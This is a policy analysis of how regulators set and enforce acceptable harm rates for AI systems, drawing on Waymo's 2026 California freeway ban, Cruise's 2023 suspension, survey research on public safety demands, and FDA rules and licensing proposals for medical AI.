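The fallback rule is the only one of the five that never adds injuries in the short run. However, a deployer can loosen the limit by neglecting the fallback. If a hospital dismissed half its scan readers and the fallback's harm rate rose from 120 to 200, the system's harm rate could quadruple without breaching its limit. The fallback's rate is therefore the right standard for deciding whether to switch a system off immediately, but a stricter limit should determine whether the developer must repair it and the hospital must hire more readers.

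A fixed ceiling needs no data on human performance and does not rise when practitioners get worse, but someone has to justify the number.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, that the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens. Engineers would then test the system against those figures, and again after every substantial update.

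The main reason for separating the stages is that engineers can measure how often a system fails but have no special authority to decide how often is acceptable. At present, developers tend to settle that question without saying so, through their choices about how to train a system or when to release it. If an authority published the figure, the people at risk could contest it. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects a decision to tolerate some deaths for the sake of mobility, and they think stating the figure openly is more honest. They also want developers to bear more of the burden of proving safety, because people who supervise automated systems tend to trust those systems too much.

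One example is an automatic emergency brake that is allowed to fail once in a billion hours, the figure used for aircraft. The authority divides this allowance among the conditions the brake's camera will meet. If the camera faces glare 10% of the time, has a scratched lens 1% of the time and always has some electronic noise, the brake could fail 4 times per billion hours of glare, 20 times per billion hours with a scratched lens and 0.4 times per billion hours from noise, and still average one failure in a billion hours.

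To test the brake, engineers start with an image in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian. They make many random variations of the image within ε and record how confident it is in its leading wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be made to with a standard transformation, the curve gives the probability that a disturbance would produce the wrong answer. The engineers repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

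This procedure covers less than the word "certified" suggests. It starts with images the system already gets right and measures how often a disturbance makes the answer wrong, so a braking system that missed 1 pedestrian in 20 in perfect conditions could still pass. Levy and Perl exclude unfamiliar situations, deliberate attacks and unfairness between groups, and they acknowledge that random variations can miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw. With language models, the scores often do not fit a bell curve even after the transformation, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold.

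The test also cannot realistically reach the aviation figure. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 billion billion images to certify a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They acknowledge that this formula is very conservative, and they have not yet certified a real braking system. In one check, on text with random typing errors, their method estimated a probability of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That gap is small, but it is more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

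The first stage is more valuable than this particular test. An authority could publicly set a harm rate, then enforce it by following up with patients and conducting secret audits. As Levy and Perl point out, tasks such as emergency triage have no long accident record, so choosing the rate will be harder than in aviation.

### When withdrawal costs more than it saves

A limit tells a regulator when a system is too dangerous, but the regulator also needs to know what withdrawal would cost. deVadoss offers a simple test. Suppose the system fails at rate p₁, the fallback fails at a lower rate p_f, and using the fallback costs an extra f per case, measured in the same units as the harm from one failure. Withdrawal then pays only if:

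p₁ − p_f > f

For example, suppose a faulty update raises the scan reader's rate to 150 injuries per 100,000 cases while the fallback's stays at 120. Withdrawal would prevent 30 injuries per 100,000 cases. If the regulator values preventing an injury at £100,000, that benefit is worth £30 a case. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile if the fallback costs hospitals an extra £20 a case. If it costs an extra £50, it would be better to keep the system running while the developer reverses the update.

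deVadoss simulated a more extreme case, in which a system's failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 cases and the fallback fails 1% of the time. The break-even cost is therefore 0.19 of a failure per case. A monitor that switched to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. When the fallback cost 0.15 per case, the total loss fell from 220 to 182. When it cost 0.20, the total loss rose to 229. A regulator who saw only the number of failures would have thought withdrawal equally successful both times.

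Counting only the AI system's own failures is even more misleading, because a system that is switched off has none. If a regulator withdrew the scan reader at its normal rate of 50, reported injuries from AI would fall from 50 to zero while actual injuries rose to 120. By that measure, withdrawal always looks like an improvement, however dangerous the fallback is. deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how often the fallback is used and how much harm it causes.

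The formula treats f as known, but the deployer usually knows it best and may exaggerate it to keep a cheap system running. Someone must also put a price on an injury. Some regulators will find that distasteful, but any decision about when to withdraw a system implies a price, even if the regulator refuses to name one. Any injuries from delay belong in p_f, as in this example, and counting them again in f would make withdrawal look too expensive.

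### Dangers that an average hides

Even a well-chosen limit can fail to protect people if it applies only to the average. In deVadoss's example of a group with a 15% failure rate, the group could make up as much as 23% of all users before the average reached the 5% limit. A regulator can prevent this by also setting a limit for each group, though this requires much larger audits. The regulator has to name the groups in advance, because a deployer that could define them afterwards might draw them to hide bad results.

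In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that acceptable safety involves more than net risk. One of his concerns is *risk transfer*, in which a technology shifts danger from some people to others. Suppose driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 70, but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 40. Passengers would benefit, while pedestrians, who never chose the cars, would face twice the danger. A rule against increasing any group's risk would prohibit this, but it could also block a change that saved many lives overall. A reasonable first step would be to restrict the cars on the streets where they hit pedestrians.

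Koopman also argues that a good overall record does not excuse negligent driving. Suppose 10 of the scan reader's 50 injuries come from one known fault that makes it misread scans of patients with metal implants. The developer could repair the fault in a week, but a limit of 80 injuries would not require it to. Regulators could instead require developers to repair any known dangerous fault by a deadline, whatever the overall rate, and to stop using the system on affected patients until then. The FAA similarly assesses each aircraft fault separately instead of asking whether flying is safe overall.

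Rare catastrophes barely change the average harm rate. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a bad update injures 5,000 patients before anyone notices, the expected number of injuries rises only from 50 to 55 a year, and the danger will probably never appear in the record. Such risks need their own limit and evidence about the design, as in aviation, where no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The equivalent safeguard for software is to release updates gradually.

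A low harm rate can also produce an intolerable total number of injuries if a system is used widely. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, two participants worried that an AI system could do catastrophic harm by repeating its mistakes systematically, whereas one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage. A cap on total injuries could stop the scan reader because it would injure 50,000 people in 100 million cases, even though average practitioners would injure 80,000 in the same cases. High use is therefore a better reason to demand repairs than to withdraw the system. A repair that prevents one injury per 100,000 cases would prevent 1,000 injuries in 100 million cases, so the developer should have to make repairs that would not be worth the expense for a system used in few cases.

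Limits can also vary by task, as they do for twin-engine aircraft at different distances from an airport. *Paper to Pixels*, which tests software for scoring a neurological examination, describes a framework by Cabitza and colleagues in which the minimum accuracy depends on how critical the task is, how well people do it and how much error clinicians normally accept. The consequences of errors matter as well as their frequency. Under strict marking, the software's accuracy fell to 75% on one part of the examination, but many of the errors were too small to affect the diagnosis, which was right 93% of the time.

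Doctors seem to want different standards for different uses of AI. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16% of those invited. Of these, 52% wanted software that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, but only 38% wanted this of software that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. They may have accepted less accuracy in screening because, without the software, those patients would see a non-specialist rather than a dermatologist. That would be a reason for a lower standard even though a non-specialist is less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

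### Whether people demand more from machines

In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, an earlier study of several specialties, 80% of respondents wanted diagnostic software to be better than the average specialist. It is less clear whether people set a stricter limit for machines than they would for humans, because most surveys cover only machines.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, compared the safety people demand of self-driving cars and human drivers in three American studies with 4,566 participants. They randomly assigned people to say how safe either a self-driving taxi or a human driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. In the first study, only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, on average, people wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of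 drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They demanded more of the machine, but they also wanted a human driver to be well above average.

One likely reason is that most people think they drive better than most others. In the second study, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half the participants about this common illusion. Those participants rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less from human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not clearly change, so overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation.

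Another widely quoted finding, that self-driving cars must be four to five times as safe as human drivers, comes from two surveys. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, and Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 people in South Korea similar questions for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Participants saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they would accept each one. Half judged human driving and half judged self-driving cars. The researchers, not the participants, worked out the multiple by comparing the risks that equal shares of each group would accept. For deaths, the ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. For injuries, it was 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea.

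The same answers show why a regulator should not simply adopt the multiple. Half the South Korean respondents said they would accept no more than about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the country's actual rate was 8.5. People evidently tolerate far more risk than they say is acceptable, at least when they need to travel.

Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked students to rate how acceptable the risk of a taxi ride was on a ten-point scale. A human-driven taxi scored 4.6, an equally safe self-driving taxi scored 4.0, and a self-driving taxi five times as safe scored 4.6. They took this as support for the multiple, but they did not test a self-driving taxi twice as safe, which might have scored just as well. In their analysis, lower trust, rather than fear or dread, explained why people found the risk of an equally safe machine less acceptable.

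Medical evidence is more mixed. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Danish radiology department after new software misread its first patient's knee X-ray. On average, 44 people would accept an error rate of 6.8% from AI and 11.3% from humans. The software's measured error rate was 13% and human readers' was 10 to 14%, so the staff wanted the software to have about half the error rate that either had shown. These averages exclude a 45th person, who would have accepted an 80% error rate from AI and raised the average for AI to about 8.4%.

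Patients in a British survey seemed to care much less about whether a person or AI read a scan first than about the service's error rate. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of them with the disease, to rank 13 imaginary services. The error rate accounted for 34% of their preferences, a second check for another 34%, speed for 21%, and whether a person or AI read the scan first for 11%, with no clear preference for either. But the analysis assumed that each feature mattered independently, so it could not show whether an error by AI bothered people more than the same error by a person. The participants were also volunteers, and more than half of those who started the survey did not finish it.

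### Whether regulators should honour the demand

Self-driving taxis and diagnostic software put the public at risk, so the public has a claim to a say in the limit. Conner (2026) points out in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that American roads kill about 40,000 people a year while commercial aviation kills almost no passengers, and attributes the difference to what political leaders decide is "safe enough". In this view, human driving is a poor benchmark because society should never have tolerated its death rate. Liu, Wang and Vincent argue that if regulators approve cars only slightly safer than human drivers, the remaining crashes could turn the public against the technology and delay its benefits.

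The main argument against a stricter limit is that people die while they wait for machines to meet it. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's mistaken belief that they drive better than average slows the cars' adoption. Lenskjold and colleagues doubt that AI always needs a lower error rate than humans, because a department short of radiologists might reasonably accept slightly more errors on simple scans to free its staff for difficult ones.

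Conner's comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because a strict limit on driverless cars leaves human drivers on the road in the meantime. But the RAND estimate is about when to admit a new technology, and part of the benefit comes from cars improving with experience. The case for tolerating early harm is therefore weaker for a system whose harm rate has stopped falling, and it does not apply to one whose rate is rising.

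Regulators should honour the parts of the demand that reflect real differences between people and machines. Copies of a system share faults and can injure many people at once, which justifies strict rules on updates, known faults and catastrophic risks. People's inflated opinions of their own driving do not justify a stricter limit for everyone. Distrust is harder to dismiss, because people may have good reason to doubt a developer's figures. Independent audits and published harm rates would address that doubt more directly than a higher safety multiple, and those who remain unconvinced could choose a human driver or doctor where one is available. Requiring the scan reader to be four times as safe as the average practitioner would mean 70 more injuries per 100,000 cases until the developer met that standard.

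## How regulators have restricted driverless cars

Waymo publishes a harm rate for its driverless taxis, so a regulator could hold them to any of the five limits in the scan-reader example, but no American regulator does. California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026 because they kept driving into closed lanes where people were working, even after Waymo had repaired the software.

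### Who can stop a driverless car

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads. To get a permit for light vehicles, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase and submit "a structured safety case", according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry passengers. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* explains that Waymo still needed the commission's approval to offer rides in San Diego after the DMV expanded the company's permitted area in November 2025.

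Under the regulations in force in 2023, California's DMV could suspend a permit if it found that the cars were not safe for public use, that the company had misrepresented safety information, or that the company's conduct created an unreasonable risk. None of these tests required an injury or a comparison with human drivers. The state's 2026 rules also let local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency zone. If a company's cars don't comply, its permit may be restricted or suspended, Sierra Daily News reports.

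Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without a license from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's main power is the recall. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, and must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that the defect exists. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use. The number that counts as significant depends partly on how dangerous the failures are.

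NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to issue one, but it must first investigate and let the manufacturer respond, and it may then have to go to court. This makes it poorly placed to stop a dangerous fleet quickly. It also doesn't test a repair before the cars return to the road. When Waymo recalled cars that might drive into floodwater, it didn't yet have a permanent repair, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing the remedy.

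Waymo can act fastest because it owns its cars and can keep all of them off a type of road within hours, for any reason. It can also let them back as soon as its safety staff are satisfied, unless a regulator has imposed conditions.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026.

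| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, updated the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo kept its freeway service running |
| 9 November | 3 | California imposed its ban on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

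Waymo gives the best account of the spring's incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo's Field Safety Committee stopped freeway driving the next day, 19 May, and the company's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, Waymo reported the recall on 12 June, within the five days allowed.

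Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, made them slow down if they might be in one, and gave staff more ability to help remotely. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, before every car had the update. Public rides returned in late July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The company said it was resuming freeway operations everywhere, "including areas with construction", in a statement quoted by Gizmodo.

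On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes both incidents. The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November, but the public did not learn of this until 17 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones. He also said that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action.

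The order bars driverless service and driverless testing on all California freeways. It does not apply in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides there too. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still use city streets.

Two more recalls followed within days, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on 30 November Waymo's only remedy for the freeway fault was still to keep its cars off freeways, so the service had no return date as December began. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to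 construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has given no timetable.

### What Waymo's safety figures measure

Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

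Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark mainly from police records. They count passenger vehicles in crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and divide by the estimated miles people drove there. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because a mile downtown is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal survey suggests that police never hear about roughly a third of them. Without that correction, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

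The serious-injury figure depends on very few crashes. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is close to the benchmarks Waymo has published. Over 270 million miles they would have 54, and a 95% reduction would leave about three. Three crashes would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 84% to 99%. Even an 84% reduction would be a large improvement.

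The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Crashes on American roads kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, or roughly three per 270 million. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo has covered almost that distance, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but a count of all deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars would include this one.

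Outside researchers are more worried about whether the figures describe the cars now on the road. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be poor evidence of how the present system performs. Suppose the current version has driven 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had four. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the current version is at least 25% safer than they are, well short of 95%. Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to allow a useful estimate sooner.

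New software can also bring new faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled a version that stopped for school buses but sometimes started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In the flood recall, filed in May 2026, the cars might slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Neither fault would necessarily have much effect on an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

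Even if the 82% average is accurate, it mostly describes city streets, so it is an especially poor guide to freeways. Waymo offered the public freeway rides for only about six months of the period, and its earlier published comparisons left freeways out.

### Whether California was right

California responded to one fault, on one kind of road, that had come back after a repair, rather than enforcing a limit on Waymo's harm rate. A hospital might similarly bar a surgeon from one operation after retraining failed. The fault had not injured anyone, so a harm-rate limit could not have caught it.

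The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the fault was harmless. Waymo says that none of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision or injury. The exact binomial upper bound from those 11 cases is 24%, so the record is compatible with nearly one entry in four injuring somebody. The true risk is probably much lower, but nobody should wait for a car to hit a road worker to find out. The consequences are also worse at freeway speed. "It's very easy to kill someone at 65 miles per hour," Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, said in TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*.

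The entries came in groups, as one would expect from cars with identical software: five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three near Burlingame. Road workers get nothing in return for this risk, and Waymo's good record with its passengers does not benefit them.

The order may have made some journeys more dangerous, which is the strongest argument against it. Freeways have no pedestrians or cross traffic, and human drivers kill fewer people per mile there than on other roads. A Waymo that now takes city streets passes more people it could hit. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, a passenger who switches to an ordinary taxi takes on more risk. Human drivers enter construction zones too, and about 900 people a year die in American work-zone crashes. The DMV has not published an estimate of how often human drivers make the same mistake,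 or of how many injuries the diverted trips would cause.

That objection would be stronger if the DMV had banned Waymo from all roads. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, where its record is best, and can work on the fault with specialists in the cars. The restriction also gives the company a reason to finish the repair. Waymo imposed the May restriction itself and alone decided when to lift it. That decision proved wrong, so it was reasonable for the DMV to insist on seeing the evidence next time. Koopman, quoted by TechSpot, called the order firmer than the industry has been used to, though it came only after at least 24 entries.

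The conditions for lifting the order are its weakest part, because "effective corrective actions" could mean anything from a convincing presentation to a year of testing. The DMV could instead ask how often the cars enter a closure when they meet one. Eleven entries would be a failure rate of 1 in 100 if the cars met 1,100 closures in October and early November, but 1 in 10,000 if they met 110,000. Without the number of closures met, nobody outside Waymo can tell how bad the fault was or whether a new version is better.

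Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without an entry to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The FAA's limits on engine shutdowns work similarly. Waymo could stage some of the closures on a test track, but the layouts would have to vary, because 3,000 passes through the same cones would be little evidence about a different layout.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

California treated Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, much more severely. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

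Cruise met DMV officials the next day and tried to show them a video of the crash. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm found that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The lawyers did not find that the company had intended to deceive.

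On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. Its reasons included that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, and the driverless service never resumed.

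The suspension would be hard to defend on harm rate alone, because a human driver had started the crash and one injury proves little about a fleet. The dragging revealed a dangerous fault, but a software update could deal with that. The omission was a stronger reason for suspension, because the DMV depends on companies to report what their cars do. Without reliable reports, officials can't tell which roads are safe for the cars, so a narrow restriction offers little protection. The DMV's stated reasons for the Waymo order concerned the company's driving, not its honesty, which is a good reason for the lighter treatment even though Waymo's fault recurred far more often.

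British tribunals make a similar distinction when they treat a doctor's dishonesty as more than a clinical failing. Companies therefore have a practical reason to report crashes fully and early. Cruise might have kept some of its permits if it had told regulators that its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

### Standards written into law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver.

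The Act sets no numerical safety standard. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if the car stops meeting this test. A company that withholds relevant safety information may be committing a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Cruise's conduct in 2023 was close to the kind of conduct this offence is meant to cover.

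None of this is fully in force. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would bring forward permits for small-scale passenger pilots to spring 2026 and aim to implement the whole Act, including the full authorisation test, in the second half of 2027.

The European Union comes closer to a numerical limit. Its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles gives one death per ten million hours as an example of an acceptable rate. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, which is more than Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by June 2026. As with the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft, a regulator could use the figure to judge a design before approval but would struggle to check it against a new version's record. The figure is also optional, because manufacturers can propose another measure if they can justify it.

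United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, describes the careful driver in more detail. In one of its models, a competent human driver takes 0.4 seconds to notice the danger when another car cuts in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking hard. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 33 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If such a driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. Engineers can test this in an afternoon without waiting for a crash, but only in situations that someone has thought to model, and a line of cones across a freeway lane needs a separate model.

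The British test would probably cover Waymo's freeway fault more directly than the European number would. A careful and competent driver does not follow six others through a row of cones, and cars that repeatedly enter closed lanes may be breaking traffic law too often, whatever their death rate.

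## Licensing and withdrawing medical AI

California could bar Waymo from its freeways because Waymo needs the state's permit to run driverless cars. US medical AI companies answer mainly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises products, while the states license the people who practise medicine. An AI system that interviews a patient and decides on treatment fits neither arrangement well. Some researchers want to license such systems like doctors, and Utah has already let one decide on prescription renewals.

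### How the FDA handles AI devices

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software that only advises health professionals, as long as they can check the basis of the advice themselves. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans is therefore a device, while one that reminds a doctor of a published guideline usually isn't.

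Most AI devices reach the market through *clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This seldom requires a trial on patients. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. Trang (2025) reported in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices.

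A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety. Since AI developers want to update their products often, Congress created an alternative in 2022, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks it might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its chest X-ray tool for a new make of scanner if the tool still finds 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images. Extending the tool to children would need a new application if the plan did not cover it.

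Once a device is in use, the FDA depends heavily on reports of harm and malfunction. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices need not. Nobody has to report how many times a device is used, so Babic and colleagues could not calculate harm rates from their 943 reports.

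The manufacturer usually decides on a recall, and the FDA then classifies it by how badly the fault could hurt someone. A software recall is often an update or a warning letter, and hospitals go on using the device, so most of these recalls are closer to remediation than to withdrawal. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distribution and tell hospitals to stop using the device. After offering a hearing, it can order a recall, but it seldom needs to because manufacturers generally act first.

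None of these powers depends on a numerical harm rate. Recent FDA policy encourages manufacturers to measure performance after release but does not generally require it. Draft guidance from January 2025, which is not binding, recommended that manufacturers describe in their applications how they would monitor a device in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in practice and detect a decline. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors, and it no longer applies the device rules to some programs that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA can still require monitoring as a condition of approving a particular device, or order a study of a device whose failure could seriously hurt people.

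### Recalls and the TruDi dispute

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical testing.

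These figures do not show how dangerous the devices were. The FDA's list includes whole scanners that contain some AI, so a recall may concern the hardware, and a conscientious company may recall a device that a careless one would not. The timing of the recalls is more informative, because a supervised trial in a few hospitals might have caught the faults that appeared within a year.

Injury reports can be even harder to interpret, as a dispute over the TruDi Navigation System shows. TruDi displays the position of surgeons' instruments during operations in the sinuses, close to the brain and the carotid arteries. Its manufacturer, Acclarent, added machine-learning software in 2021. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly three years before the change, including one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events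 afterwards. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown instruments in the wrong place.

Two patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to the strokes they had after surgery. One plaintiff also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the technology. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The FDA also warns that a report does not prove that a device caused an injury. No court had decided either case when Reuters published.

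The reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. Integra or the hospitals could probably supply the number of operations with each version. Investigators would also need a rate for comparison, because sinus surgeons sometimes injure arteries without any navigation system. A British heart surgeon with a suspicious record would have had both the number of operations and the comparison rate checked within months.

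### The proposal to license AI as a practitioner

In November 2025, Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that generative medical AI be licensed much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They argued that the FDA's device rules suit a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. But one company may build a generative model, another may fine-tune it, and a third may add functions, with nobody clearly answerable for the result. The following table simplifies the parallels set out by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, where Bressman is a fellow.

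| Stage | What the AI system or its developer would face |
|---|---|
| Examination | Technical tests of each skill the system is meant to have |
| "Residency" | A supervised pilot in an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | A list of permitted tasks and patients, and how independently it may work |
| Local permission | Approval and monitoring by each hospital, which can switch the system off |
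| Retesting | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory repairs, suspension or loss of the licence |

Trang says the licence would cover the base model. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal digital licensing board, but also describe a system where the FDA assesses models before release and state medical boards handle discipline. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. It would be more open than the American register of disciplinary actions against doctors, which the public cannot search by name, and more useful, because copies of a model share its faults.

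In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel gave more detail in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, as well as any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it succeeded, it might be licensed to take patients' histories and recommend next steps in a rural clinic, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would set binding standards for every state.

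The median is a stricter standard than doctors face, since they need only pass and about half of them score below the median. It may also be awkward to apply because the first of the three exams has reported only pass or fail since 2022, so the examiners would have to calculate and release a median that candidates no longer see.

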